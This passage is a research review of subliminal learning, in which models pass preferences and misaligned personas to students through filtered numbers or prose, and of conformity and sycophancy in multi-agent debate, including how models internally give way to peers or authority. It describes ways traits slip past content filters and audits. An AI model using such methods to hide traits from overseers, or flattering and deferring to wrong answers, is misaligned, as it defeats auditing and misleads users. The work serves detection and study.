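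Feng and colleagues chose the learning rate that produced the strongest preference among students that still wrote coherently. An engineer would more likely choose the rate at which students best predict unseen number sequences. When the researchers did this, the cat and dolphin preferences still passed best at low ranks, but the owl and dog preferences hardly passed at any rank. Their experiments show what can happen under favourable settings, and an ordinary training run may well pass on weaker preferences.

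They also used the same default system prompt in training and testing, so their results do not contradict Nief and colleagues' finding about prompts. LoRA is not the cause of subliminal learning, but the effect is as sensitive to context as Nief and colleagues describe.

### When a related trait gains more

A test that looks only for the teacher's own trait can miss part of what passed. Zhao and Zhong measured this with a trait-transfer matrix, which has a row for each teacher's trait z and a column for each trait z′ that a student might express. Each entry is

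SL(z, z′) = average over questions q of log [P_after(z′ | q) / P_before(z′ | q)]

where P_before and P_after are the student's probabilities of answering z′ before and after it trains on data from the teacher with trait z. Entries on the diagonal measure the usual kind of subliminal learning. The matrix need not be symmetric, since an emerald-loving teacher may raise "green" more than a green-loving teacher raises "emerald".

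Across 30 experimental conditions with 30 teachers each, some other trait gained more than the teacher's own in 678 of 900 cases, or 75.3%. The teacher's own trait gained the most in the remaining 24.7%. Each trait had 29 competitors, so if the gains were random, the teacher's own would come first in only 3.3% of cases, about one-seventh of the observed rate.

The rest of the explanation is that related traits affect the teacher in similar ways. A prompt about emerald shifts the teacher's activations and number probabilities much as a prompt about green does, so the numbers are evidence for both. In 56.4% of all cases, a trait from the same group, such as another colour of similar hue, gained more than the teacher's own trait. Students also tend to move toward a whole family of traits early in training and separate its members only later, so a student whose training stops early may have learned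 "greenish" better than "emerald".

The gains are relative, so they can be misleading. If "emerald" rises from 0.1% to 0.2%, its gain is log 2, or 0.69. If "green" rises from 2% to 3%, its gain is only log 1.5, or 0.41, even though its probability rose by ten times as much. Zhao and Zhong repeated the comparison with the final probabilities and again found that other traits often ranked above the teacher's, though they were not always the same traits as before.

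Related traits tended to rise together in all 30 conditions, which included five models from four families and data such as random tokens, chemical symbols, mathematics solutions and Python code. The teacher and student always started from the same model, so the matrix does not measure transfer between families.

### Ten generations of students

A student's outputs can become the training data for another student. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) followed an owl preference through ten such steps. They fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 90 short texts about owls. Each copy then wrote 30,000 number sequences, and a filter removed any that contained letters. A fresh copy of the original model trained on the remaining sequences, then wrote new ones to train the next fresh copy.

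The researchers tested each generation on 20 questions that ask the model to choose an animal, such as which species a podcast should cover. The three teachers mentioned owls every time. Their first students did so in 55.6% of answers, and the tenth generation in 21.1%. The original model never mentioned them in 300 answers. The first step was the only one where the source had learned from owl text and the receiver from numbers. Each later step preserved about 90% of the previous rate on average.

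Vo and colleagues also looked for the preference in the students' activations. For each question they computed

score = v · (h_student − h_original)

where h is the residual-stream vector at the last token of the question, and v is a direction of length 1. They built v from the difference between the owl-loving teachers and the original model, always leaving out the teacher of the lineage they were measuring. In the tenth generation, this score was still 57.5% of the teacher's at the layer they mainly used.

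The two measures disagreed when the researchers removed the system prompt. The tenth-generation students never mentioned owls in 180 answers, yet their scores were positive on every question. To check whether this trace could affect behaviour, Vo and colleagues took the average difference in activations between a tenth-generation student and the original model, and added it to the original model's activations. With the system prompt empty, the steered model mentioned owls in 18.9% of answers. It never mentioned them when the added difference came from a control lineage, which had never had an owl-loving teacher.

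This fits Nief and colleagues' finding that students express a trait mainly in the context where they learned it. Without the prompt, the trace also shrank to about 30% of its usual size, so it may have been too weak to change the answers. The steering was strong by comparison, since the added vector was nearly as long as the activations.

A score can be positive without a working preference. Scores were also positive along a meaningless direction, which the researchers built by subtracting one set of dolphin prompts from another. A fourth lineage never passed on its preference. It still scored 15 to 18% of its teacher's value with the usual prompt, but steering with its trace almost never produced owls.

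That lineage died out because its teacher answered most of the number prompts with words, so only 444 of its 30,000 outputs passed the filter. To test whether the small amount of data was to blame, Vo and colleagues trained students on 444 sequences from one of the successful lineages. These students mentioned owls in 3.9% of answers, close to the original model's 2.5% on those questions, while a student trained on the full dataset reached 36.7%. The lack of data is therefore enough to explain the failure. The filter stopped the trait by discarding nearly all the outputs, so the trait might have passed on if the teacher had generated more.

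Nobody could have predicted this from the teachers' behaviour. Eight teachers that differed only in their random seed all mentioned owls every time, but the share of their outputs that passed the filter ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%. Vo and colleagues picked two of the three successful lineages because their teachers had high pass rates, and chose only the third in advance. The 21.1% therefore describes these three lineages and is not an estimate for a typical teacher. Ten generations are also too few to tell whether the preference is slowly disappearing or settling above zero.

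Real chains of models could behave differently. Every student here started again from the original model, which limits how far a trait can build up. If a developer instead kept training the same model on each new batch, the trait might fade more slowly or grow.

### Transfer between model families

Traits do not transfer reliably through numbers between models that started from different weights, according to Anthropic's summary of the original experiments. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did pass preferences to each other, probably because OpenAI had trained both from the same checkpoint.

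Larger experiments have since found weak transfer between model families. Feng and colleagues trained a Llama student on a million number sequences from a Qwen model with a preference for cats. Before training, the student never named the cat in 1,000 answers. Afterwards it did so in a few percent of them, while Qwen students trained on the same data reached 57 to 80%, so the difference in family reduced the effect by well over 90%. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found statistically significant transfer through numbers between two other families, Pythia and OLMo.

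Ordinary language crosses between families much more easily. In Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, no teacher writes anything. The researchers start from an existing preference dataset, in which each prompt p comes with a preferred response r⁺ and a rejected one r⁻. A system prompt s describes some behaviour, and a model scores each example by how much s strengthens its preference for r⁺:

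score = [log P(r⁺ | s, p) − log P(r⁻ | s, p)] − [log P(r⁺ | p) − log P(r⁻ | p)]

They then train a student on the highest-scoring examples, without the system prompt. In one case the behaviour was answering in Spanish, and the student did so even though the dataset contained no Spanish. The method also worked for animal preferences and for an evil persona, and the effects carried over to students from other model families.

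The explanation rests on an approximation. Suppose that each system prompt s has a vector φ(s), each prompt and response together have a vector ψ(p, r), and

log P(r | s, p) ≈ φ(s) · ψ(p, r)

An example's score then measures how far the example points along φ(s) − φ(∅), the direction from no system prompt to the system prompt s. Most examples have nothing to do with Spanish or owls, but nearly all point slightly toward or away from them by chance.

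Selecting examples that happen to point slightly along the owl direction makes those small chance alignments add up. If 10,000 examples are each a vector of length 1 in 10,000 dimensions, with a component of 0.01 along the owl direction and the rest random, their owl components sum to 100. The random parts mostly cancel, leaving a total of about 1 along any other direction. An auditor reading the examples one at a time would have to detect a component of 0.01 in each.

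Syla and Li (2026), in lecture notes also titled *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, say that transfer between families requires fine-tuning to change mainly φ(∅), the model's default behaviour, and the vectors ψ(p, r) to be roughly the same in different models. The second condition is plausible for prose, since all these models learned from similar text, but less so for number sequences, where Blank and colleagues found that a trait's side effects differ from one model to another. According to Vo and colleagues, Aden-Ali and colleagues suspect this is why number sequences rarely transfer traits between families, but a direct test is still missing.

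Some of the transfer through text may also come from its meaning. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) reports that preferences for people, countries and religions pass between model families through ordinary answers that had been filtered for references to them. Feng and colleagues had a different model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, judge a sample of the answers meant to convey a preference for Catholicism. It rejected about half of those containing words such as "grace" or "reverence", but only 2% of the others. When they regenerated the data and filtered it with Gemini, student models named Catholicism roughly half as often. So part of the signal came from faint references of the kind the first filter was meant to catch. A similar student model from another family could learn from these too, but bare numbers contain few of them.

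### Filtering, testing and choosing a teacher

A better filter can therefore reduce transfer through prose, but even a perfect one would only remove examples whose content gives the trait away. Developers also need to examine the dataset as a whole. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes one way to do this, by searching for a system prompt that fits the data. On preference data selected for flattery or misalignment, the method recovered prompts describing those traits. Because training settings also matter, a dataset that looks harmless in a trial with full fine-tuning and 10,000 examples may pass on a trait when someone uses LoRA or generates more examples.

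The students themselves should be tested with the system prompt from training, with the one planned for deployment and with none. Otherwise a tester may miss a trait by leaving out the words that trigger it. The questions should cover related traits and include everyday requests. Feng and colleagues found that many students answered "Qwen" when asked for their favourite animal in one word, but still brought up the teacher's animal in ordinary answers. Testers can also check the probability of a trait's name, since it can rise before the trait appears in sampled text.

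Examining a student model's internals can help detect a trait that its behaviour doesn't reveal. Vo and colleagues' score requires access to the teachers and a known trait, which an outside auditor may not have. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) propose a "weight lens" that works from the weights of a single trained student. It identified the trait of nearly every student they tested, including traits that did not appear in images generated with the student's help.

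Choosing a teacher from another model family greatly weakens the transfer of traits through numbers, and probably through other data whose patterns are specific to one model, but it offers much less protection when the student trains on prose. The protection depends on the models having different starting weights, which you can't always tell from the product names. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 passed traits to each other, whereas Qwen2.5 models of different sizes did not. Switching families also has a drawback, because Li, Kong and colleagues found that students learned more broadly useful skills from teachers with the same base model. A developer who wants those skills should test the teacher for unwanted traits before generating any data, since a student with the same base model is the most likely to inherit them.

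## Whose answer survives when two models disagree

In distillation, engineers decide the direction of influence in advance, because they train only the student. When two finished models discuss a question, either one may end up with the other's answer. Laustsen and colleagues applied their role-swapping test to seven open-weight models: Gemma 3 (4 and 27 billion parameters), Llama 3 (8 and 70 billion), Qwen2.5 (7 and 72 billion) and GPT-OSS (20 billion). In three tasks with two possible labels each, the models judged whether a statement was positive or negative, whether a remark was sarcastic, and whether the answer to a commonsense question was yes or no.

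In the first round, each model labeled a text ten times independently. In the second, the receiver got its own earlier label and explanation along with those of the peer that disagreed, then labeled the text ten more times.

### Influence and backfire scores

Suppose the peer argues for label y. Let p(y) be the share of first-round runs in which the receiver gave that label, and p(y | peer) the share in the second round. The raw shift is

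Δ = p(y | peer) − p(y)

If a receiver labels a remark sarcastic 9 times in 10, but only 2 times in 10 after its peer argues that the remark is literal, the probability of "literal" has risen from 0.1 to 0.8, a raw shift of 0.7. Positive shifts go into the influence score, which runs from 0 to 1, and negative shifts go into a separate backfire score, which runs from −1 to 0. If a receiver labels a remark literal 4 times in 10 before its peer argues for that label and never does so afterward, the shift is −0.4.

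Laustsen and colleagues make two corrections. First, when the peer is consistent, they rescale the receiver's shift so that its maximum is 1. The receiver in the first example already gave the peer's label once in ten, so it could shift by 0.9 at most, and rescaling would turn its 0.7 into about 0.78. Second, they sort disagreements by whether each model always gives one label, always gives the other, or gives both. The two models can disagree in seven of these combinations, and the final score is the unweighted average over the seven.

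That average keeps one common kind of disagreement from dominating, which matters because models favour some labels over others. On the sarcasm task, Llama 70B gave one label to 73% of the texts in all ten runs. When both models were consistent, the influence score was 0.90 if GPT-OSS argued for that label and 0.25 if it argued against it. But the average also gives a rare kind of disagreement as much weight as a common one. In one pairing, one kind covered 18 texts and another reached the cap of 7,000. An influence score therefore doesn't measure how likely a receiver is to adopt the other model's answer in an ordinary disagreement.

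### The listener matters more than the speaker

These are the influence scores between the four largest models on the sarcasm task, averaged from the published scores for each kind of disagreement:

| Receiver | Peer: Gemma 27B | Peer: GPT-OSS 20B | Peer: Llama 70B | Peer: Qwen 72B | Susceptibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 27B | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.19 | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.28 |
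| Llama 70B | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Qwen 72B | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Persuasiveness | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.49 | |

A model's susceptibility is its average score as receiver, and its persuasiveness is its average score as peer. Influence within a pair is usually lopsided. For example, Qwen moved Llama by 0.53, while Llama moved Qwen by 0.13. But the models can't be ranked from leaders to followers, because Gemma was the most susceptible and also one of the more persuasive.

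The models varied more in susceptibility than in persuasiveness, with standard deviations of 0.19 and 0.10 over all three tasks. It therefore mattered more which model was being persuaded than which was persuading it. With only four models, this mostly describes those four, though the difference is large.

Averages also hide differences between pairs. GPT-OSS was the hardest model for others to move, but another run of GPT-OSS moved it by 0.67. This comparison is not quite fair, because a model can disagree with itself only on texts to which it gives both labels. But even on texts where both models wavered between labels, the other three moved GPT-OSS by no more than 0.21. The quality of the arguments probably explains some of this. When Laustsen and colleagues swapped the explanations, so that GPT-OSS read its own argument as if it came from Llama, the score rose from 0.11 to 0.39.

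Models that answered more consistently when alone were more susceptible to persuasion, with a rank correlation of 0.61 over the twelve combinations of model and task. Laustsen and colleagues report that Gemma 27B labelled 99.95% of the sarcasm texts consistently, although their table of first-round labels implies 97.9%. Its susceptibility was 0.89. Gemma's consistency may have come more from favouring one label than from assessing each text. It gave the same label to 92% of the texts in every run, whereas human annotators had split them roughly evenly between the two labels.

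Larger models had no systematic advantage over smaller ones when they disagreed. Gemma 4B moved Gemma 27B by about 0.81 on both sarcasm and sentiment, and Gemma 27B moved Gemma 4B by 0.90 on sarcasm and 0.77 on sentiment. Qwen was an exception. On sarcasm, the 7B model moved the 72B model by only 0.16, while the 72B model moved the 7B model by 0.49. GPT-OSS was the smallest of the four models in the table and the most persuasive on sarcasm. The researchers paired the smaller models only within their own families, so they did not test whether Gemma 4B could persuade Llama 70B.

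In their averages for pairs of different models, shifts were largest on sentiment, the easiest task, at about 0.67, compared with about 0.58 on commonsense questions and 0.49 on sarcasm. Yet they write that shifts were larger on harder tasks.

### When an argument backfires

Exchanges backfired with an average probability of about 15% on sarcasm, 12% on commonsense questions and 7% on sentiment, and the probability exceeded 40% in some pairs. Only a receiver that wavered in the first round can show this effect, because one that gave its own label all ten times cannot become more consistent.

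Qwen 72B backfired most strongly on every task. This seems to have happened more because it anchored on its own earlier answer, which was included in the second-round prompt, than because it reacted against its peer. When the researchers removed that answer from the prompt, Llama's influence on Qwen rose from 0.13 to 0.76, and Qwen's backfire score went from −0.58 to −0.03. Llama 70B behaved almost the same with or without its earlier answer, so anchoring varies between models.

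### Answers that change without a peer's help

As in Hu and Qu's experiments, a receiver may change its answer simply because someone asks again. To check for this, Laustsen and colleagues also showed receivers a peer that agreed with them. The four largest models changed their labels at most 8% of the time. On sarcasm, however, Llama 8B abandoned its less common label 83% of the time even when it had given that label ten times out of ten and Llama 70B agreed. It did so 84% of the time when Llama 70B disagreed, though on only 20 texts. We can therefore learn almost nothing about the peer from the published score for that kind of disagreement.

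An agreeing peer may also keep a receiver from changing an answer it would have changed alone, so this check cannot replace a second attempt without any peer. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) included that control. Five copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answered 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice exam questions. The copies disagreed on 1,040 of the questions for which second-round data exist, giving 5,200 agent-question pairs. Starting from the same first answer, each agent then answered again under three separate conditions: reconsidering alone, seeing only its peers' answers, and seeing their answers and reasoning.

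The three responses together place each pair in one of five groups:

| What the agent did | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Changed its answer when reconsidering alone | 1,923 | 37.0% |
| Kept it alone, but switched to a peer's answer after seeing the peers' answers | 960 | 18.5% |
| Kept it in both those conditions, but switched to a peer's answer after reading the reasoning | 487 | 9.4% |
| Showed another pattern of change | 143 | 2.8% |
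| Never changed | 1,687 | 32.4% |

Hao and colleagues call the second group strict conformity. They divide its size by the number of pairs that were stable alone (5,200 − 1,923 = 3,277), which gives a rate of 29.3%. Without the control, the peers' answers would have seemed to cause 2,436 changes, or 46.9% of all pairs. But 1,342 of those agents also changed their answers when alone, though not always to the same option.

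The 29.3% is still not a pure measure of peer influence, because an agent that kept its answer once when alone might have changed it on another try. The counts suggest this, since 581 agents changed their answers when alone but kept them after seeing the peers' answers, while 1,094 did the opposite. The net increase in changes after seeing the peers' answers is 513 pairs, or about 10% of the total. Some of the 581 agents may have been unstable, and others may have kept their answers because a peer gave the same one.

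The baseline also depends on the prompt's wording. On another set of questions, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when told to answer again and 16.7% when told to reconsider. The baseline varies even more between models. On MMLU-Pro disagreements, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 11.9% of its answers when reconsidering alone, while Qwen3-Plus changed 74.1%. Seeing its peers' answers lowered Qwen3-Plus's rate to 47.8%, so peers can make a model change fewer answers overall while still drawing some of its answers toward their own.

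Agents were much more likely to keep an answer if other agents shared it. Among agents that had kept a correct answer when alone, 68% switched to a peer's wrong one if none of their four peers agreed with them, compared with 6% if three did. Agents were also somewhat more likely to keep correct answers than wrong ones. After adjusting for peer support, they switched from a correct answer to a peer's wrong one in 24.4% of cases, and from a wrong answer to an available correct one in 33.1%.

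Predicting whether an agent will adopt a peer's answer is easier than predicting whether the adoption will do harm. Hao and colleagues tested a prompt encouraging independence on the fifth of agents most likely to switch. Harmful adoption fell by 1.4 percentage points and helpful adoption by 2.1, with no detectable change in accuracy, so telling a model to resist its peers is a poor remedy if nobody knows which peers are right.

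### Agreement with a message and adoption of its answer

An agent can write that it strongly agrees with a peer and still keep its own answer. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) recorded agents' stated agreement separately from their positions. Committees of two or three models debated 50 opinion questions from international surveys, such as whether a university education matters more for a boy than for a girl. Some committees used copies of one model, others used different models from one family, and others mixed models from three developers. On every turn, a member wrote a reply, rated its agreement with the message it was answering, and stated its current position. The other members saw only the reply. Qian also assigned each turn a friendly, neutral or hostile tone.

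The study examined these debates at five layers:

| Layer | Measurement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | The member's own rating of its agreement | "Strongly agree" in 70.7–96.3% of friendly replies and 9.5–19.3% of hostile ones |
| B | An outside model's rating of the reply | Matched the member's own rating in 81.8–92.2% of replies |
| C | Whether the member switched options on a turn | Switched in 4.1–5.2% of turns |
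| D | The probability of the option it already held, in two open-weight models | Rose on average from 92.1% to 95.5% in one and from 96.3% to 96.9% in the other |
| E | Whether its last option matched its first | Unchanged in 92.2–96.6% of comparisons |

Tone therefore strongly affected what members said about each other's messages, while their answers mostly stayed the same. At layer B, the outside model closely matched the members' own ratings without seeing them or the tone instruction, which suggests that the stated agreement was related to the content of the replies.

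Switches were concentrated in exchanges where a peer mildly disagreed and the member then strongly agreed with the objection. In these exchanges, the member switched every time in committees of one model or one model family and 55% of the time in mixed committees, though each of these groups contained 20 turns or fewer. Members that kept disagreeing switched at most 3.1% of the time.

A peer can also weaken a model's support for its reasoning without changing its conclusion. Qian had the two open-weight models rate their own earlier positions from 1 to 7, once after the peer's argument and once after neutral filler of similar length. When both sides were mildly disagreeing, Qwen3.8-27B's average rating was 5.81 after the argument and 6.74 after the filler. The other model, Inkling, averaged 6.84 and 6.97. These ratings measure a response in one context and do not show a lasting change of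 view.

In another experiment, Qian secretly told one member to oppose the message it was answering. The share of recipients that replied with mild disagreement rose from 25.7% to 76.0%, but the share that switched options rose only from 6.4% to 7.7%.

These rates are much lower than the earlier ones, but they come from a different mix of cases. Laustsen and colleagues, and Hao and colleagues in their second round, studied only cases in which the models had given different answers. Qian's committees also included members that started with the same answer and so had no different answer to adopt. In the debate about university education, for example, two members both completely rejected the statement and argued about why. Opinion questions also have no correct answer for a debate to move toward.

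One result does match the earlier test with Qwen 72B. Before Qwen3.8-27B gave its first answer, it assigned an average probability of 45.9% to the option it went on to choose. At its next turn, with that answer in its context, the probability was 93.0%. For Inkling it rose from 77.7% to 98.7%. Qian attributes this jump to the model having stated an answer at all. In both studies, then, having its own earlier words in context seems to be much of the reason a model keeps its answer.

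### Changing without becoming like the speaker

A receiver can also change without moving closer to its peer. In an August 2026 experiment, researchers ran two identical copies of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, before chatbots had instruction tuning. Both copies wrote messages of up to 35 tokens about the shape of the Earth for 200 rounds. An agent running alone received three of its own earlier messages as input. In the one-way condition, the speaker still received only its own messages, while the listener received three of its own and up to three of the speaker's. In the two-way condition, both agents received each other's messages as well as their own. The researchers repeated each condition ten times at each of two sampling temperatures, using matching random seeds.

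The pipeline labelled fallback records F and all other outputs O or D. The outcome measure was the fraction of outputs labelled D. The researchers treated D as an operational category, so this fraction is useful for comparing conditions, but its absolute value has no clear meaning. By this measure, the one-way listener settled into a third pattern, different from both the speaker's behaviour and its own when alone.

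The two agents had the same weights and temperature but different inputs. The speaker saw only its own messages, as it would have alone, while the listener also saw the speaker's. The added messages changed how likely the listener was to move from one kind of output to another, but its resulting proportions of each kind didn't have to match the speaker's.

Suppose, ignoring F outputs, that an agent alone switches to D in 2% of the rounds it starts in O, and back to O in 8% of the rounds it starts in D. It will spend 2/(2 + 8), or 20%, of its time in D. If the speaker's messages raise the listener's O-to-D rate to 8%, the listener will spend half its time in D, while the speaker stays at 20%. These numbers are invented, but the researchers' simplified theory also describes the agents as moving between such states.

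The two copies behaved alike on average before they interacted, so any lasting change in the listener's average behaviour had to move it away from the speaker's starting point. The speaker did not need to respond to anything, and the researchers compare its contribution to a pre-recorded tape. When both agents listened, both changed and ended up in a similar state that neither had shown alone, so neither had adopted the other's original behaviour.

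## What happens inside a model that gives way to its peers

When a model drops its answer for a peer's, the change alone doesn't show when the new answer took over, which part of the peer's message caused the change, or what remains of the old answer. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) investigates these questions by looking inside three open-weight models: Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. Three copies of one model answered each of 2,400 questions about knowledge, moral judgement and safety. In later rounds, each copy read its own previous response and those of the other two, then answered again. In the control condition, called reflection, each copy got the same prompt without the peers' responses. Because the peers are copies of the same model, the differences between model pairs described in the previous section don't apply here.

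The main measure is the adoption margin. If X is the receiver's previous answer and Y is the answer of a peer that disagrees, the margin is

m = log p(Y) − log p(X)

The researchers append the opening of the final-answer line to the text and read the probability of each option at that point. If X has a probability of 0.8 and Y has 0.1, m is −2.08. If a message changes the probabilities to 0.4 and 0.5, m rises to 0.22, a shift of 2.30. Each increase of 1 in m multiplies the ratio of p(Y) to p(X) by about 2.7.

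### Answers that change before the reasoning starts

To find out when a new answer takes over, Batra and colleagues collected responses in which an agent had changed its answer. They cut off its written reasoning at various points and forced it to answer there. At the earliest point, the agent had read the round's message but written nothing. These are the percentages of changes in which the forced answer already matched the one the agent eventually gave:

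| Model | Debate | Reflection | Average difference on the same questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65.4 | 22.3 | 40.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.4 | 35.4 | 15.6 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 48.5 | 12.6 | 35.9 |

For roughly half to two-thirds of the changes in debate, reading the peers' responses was enough to cause the change, and the reasoning that followed probably justified the new answer more than it produced it. For Qwen, this was true of every change on questions of verifiable knowledge. The comparison with reflection is a little uneven, though, because a debating agent is shown a specific alternative, while a reflecting agent has to come up with one.

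Forcing an early answer does not by itself make answers look settled. Among agents that kept their answer, the forced answer matched 97–99% of the time in both conditions. Replacing Qwen's reasoning with neutral filler left the gap between debate and reflection intact, but inserting reasoning about a different question shrank it from 43 points to 4.6. Most of the drop came from reflection, where the match rate rose to 48.0%. In debate it fell only to 52.6%, so over half of the answers that changed in debate still matched after the irrelevant reasoning was inserted.

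A model can also write correct reasoning and then give an answer that contradicts it. In *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026) asked Gemma-2-9B what to expect in the urine of a patient with untreated diabetes. It correctly reasoned that bicarbonate would be low, whether or not the prompt included a wrong hint from a physician. With the hint, however, it chose the physician's option, which listed bicarbonate as high.

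### The answer, the argument and the author

Batra and colleagues next compared complete peer messages with versions that contained only the final answer or only the reasoning. In Qwen, relative to no peer message, the answer alone raised the margin by 0.59, the reasoning alone by 1.31 and the full message by 1.95. The reasoning's share of the two separate effects was therefore 1.31/(0.59 + 1.31), or 69%. It was 60% in Gemma, and 66% in Llama on questions about values. These shares are only rough, because the separate effects did not always add up to the effect of the full message. Their sum was 0.69 too low in Llama and 0.43 too high in Gemma.

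The reasoning also usually reveals the answer even after the final line is removed, so the 69% figure may overstate how much the argument itself contributes.

Arguments can sway a model considerably, but other evidence suggests that learning which answers its peers endorse can also have a large effect. In *Not Just RLHF*, Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B three arguments for a wrong answer on questions where it had assigned the correct answer a probability above 0.8. It gave in on 36% of questions when the arguments had no names attached, and on 81% after the researchers added a line saying that all three agreed. When one of three named peers argued for the correct answer instead, the model gave in on 5% of questions rather than 76%. Stating the correct answer without an argument produced 80–90% of that reduction.

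The label saying who wrote a text also affects how much the text influences the receiver. Batra and colleagues swapped the receiver's previous response with a peer's but left the labels in place, so the peer's words appeared as the receiver's own. Labelling a text as the receiver's own moved the margin toward that text's answer by 0.75 in Qwen, 1.09 in Llama and 1.30 in Gemma, which multiplies the ratio of the two probabilities by 2.1 to 3.7. Moving the text to another place in the prompt shifted the margin by at most 0.03.

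Kumarappan and Mujoo found something similar with the roles that chat models use to separate the user's text from their own. Llama gave in on 76% of questions when the peers' arguments were in the user's turn, and on 98% when the same arguments appeared as its own earlier turns. With deliberately weak arguments, the rates were 30% and 93%. But presenting the arguments as the output of a tool also raised the rate to 98%, so the model may be less critical of several kinds of text that don't come from the user, not just its own words. A developer who passes a peer's message to an agent as a tool result could make the agent more likely to accept it.

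The receiver's existing preferences matter as well. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, studied answers suggested by tools, users and other sources. In terms of the adoption margin, their model is

m_after = w · m_before + t

where m_before is the margin without the suggestion, t is the push that the suggestion gives, and w is the weight that the receiver's earlier preference keeps. A receiver that updated by Bayes' rule would have w = 1. On arithmetic problems, w was between 0.20 and 0.65 in all nine models for which they estimated it.

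Suppose a receiver starts at −2.08, as in the earlier example. With w = 0.4, its margin is −0.83 before the push is added. A push of 0.9 would then change its answer, whereas a Bayesian receiver would need about 2.1. Suggestions that are already plausible to the receiver need the smallest push, so models readily accept wrong answers that resemble their own typical mistakes. This is a particular problem when the peers are copies of the receiver.

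### Track record and status

To compare the effects of reliability and prestige, Batra and colleagues described the peer as either a tenured professor in the field or an ordinary member of the public, with a strong, poor or unknown record on similar questions. These are the resulting changes in the margin toward the peer's answer:

| Change in the description | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
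| Professor instead of ordinary person, record unknown | +0.08 | +0.01 | +0.79 |
| Strong instead of poor record, ordinary person | +0.56 | +0.88 | +1.91 |
| Professor with a poor record instead of no description | −0.20 | −0.99 | −0.97 |

Track record had a larger effect than status in every model, and being a professor did not make up for a poor record. The comparison somewhat favors track record, because a poor record is a reason to distrust someone, while being an ordinary person is not.

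The researchers also copied the difference between two descriptions into the model's activations, after scaling the record and status differences to the same size. The record still had about 4 times the effect of status in Qwen, 14 times in Llama and 1.4 times in Gemma, so its stronger effect doesn't depend on causing a larger internal change.

Studies disagree about whether a source's status alone makes a model more likely to accept a wrong answer, even when they test the same model, Llama-3.1-8B. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had users state a wrong answer and introduce themselves as beginners, intermediates or experts. Stated expertise changed the rate of agreement by at most 4.4 percentage points in any of seven models. Yet when Joswin and colleagues attributed a wrong hint on a medical question to a board-certified physician, Llama's accuracy fell from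 roughly 60% to 15%. The same hint had almost no effect when attributed to a first-year medical student.

The difference must come from the prompts or questions, since the model can't explain it. Joswin and colleagues put the hint after the question and used ranks within the profession the question was about, while Wang and colleagues put the user's opinion first. No experiment has varied these features one at a time.

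A message's influence may depend more on whether it looks like evidence than on whether its author is prestigious. When Hu and Qu presented the wrong answer as a retrieved reference, it overturned 80.4% of correct answers, about as many as when they attributed it to a panel of experts. When they presented it as a corrupted log, it overturned 67.7%, about the same as when they gave no source.

### How the message reaches the answer

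In a standard transformer, only attention can carry a peer's message to the position where the answer begins. Batra and colleagues therefore blocked attention, by setting the scores from later tokens to the peers' messages to minus infinity, which makes the corresponding weights zero. They calculated the share of the influence that this removed as

share removed = [m(normal) − m(blocked)] / [m(normal) − m(filler)]

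where "filler" means that neutral text of the same length replaces the peers' messages. If the margin is 1.0 with the messages, −1.0 with filler and −0.6 with attention blocked, blocking has removed 80% of the influence.

Blocking attention in every layer that has it removed 132% of the influence in Llama, 117% in Gemma and 80% in Qwen. A share above 100% means that blocking lowered the margin more than replacing the messages did, and Batra and colleagues interpret it as all of the influence. As a check, they blocked attention to an equally long part of the receiver's own earlier response. This increased the peers' influence by 14% in Qwen and 20% in Gemma, so hiding text does not by itself explain the reduction.

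Qwen kept some of the influence because it is a hybrid model. Only 8 of its 32 layers use ordinary attention, which accesses each earlier token separately. The other 24 are recurrent layers called Gated DeltaNet, which process the text in order and update a fixed-size state at every token. By the time the model reaches the answer, that state mixes the peers' messages with everything else, so a mask cannot block the messages separately.

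The remaining fifth of the influence must therefore have passed through the recurrent layers. That isn't necessarily their normal share, because the two kinds of layer may duplicate or build on each other's computation. The study also included only one hybrid model, so the figure may differ in others. Still, examining only Qwen's attention would miss part of how peers affect it.

Most of the information in the messages reaches the answer indirectly, apparently through the tokens in between. Blocking attention to the messages from the answer position alone removed only about 20–30% of the influence, even across all attention layers.

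To find the layers at which peer pressure reaches the answer position, Kumarappan and Mujoo ran Llama-3.1-8B with and without the peers' arguments, then copied the activations at that position from the run without the arguments into the run with them. Copying at layers 10 to 12 had no effect, because later layers brought the pressure in again. Copying at layer 16 restored most of the correct answer's lost probability, and copying at layer 18 or later restored 97% of it. The pressure therefore reaches the answer position mainly between layers 14 and 18 of 32, through attention. Chat training doesn't seem to be the main cause, since base models gave in at least as often as their chat versions in 10 of 12 comparisons.

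### A premise that survives the change of answer

None of these experiments shows whether a model that gives in has lost the basis for its original answer. Ni and Zou tested this with the questions described in the first section, in which agents had to work out an unstated middle step, such as "Spain" for the Sagrada Familia. Three scripted peers then agreed on a wrong answer, such as Rome. The test included only facts the model knew (3–9% of those available) and only agents that had first answered correctly.

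Qwen3.5-4B gave in on 8% of questions, Qwen3.6-27B on 39%, Gemma-4-E4B on 25% and Llama-3.1-8B on 90%. These rates depend heavily on the question format. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) reports that, across 23 open-weight models, unanimous wrong peers overturned 22.8% of correct answers when the questions were multiple-choice, but 71.0% when the models had to recall the answer without options.

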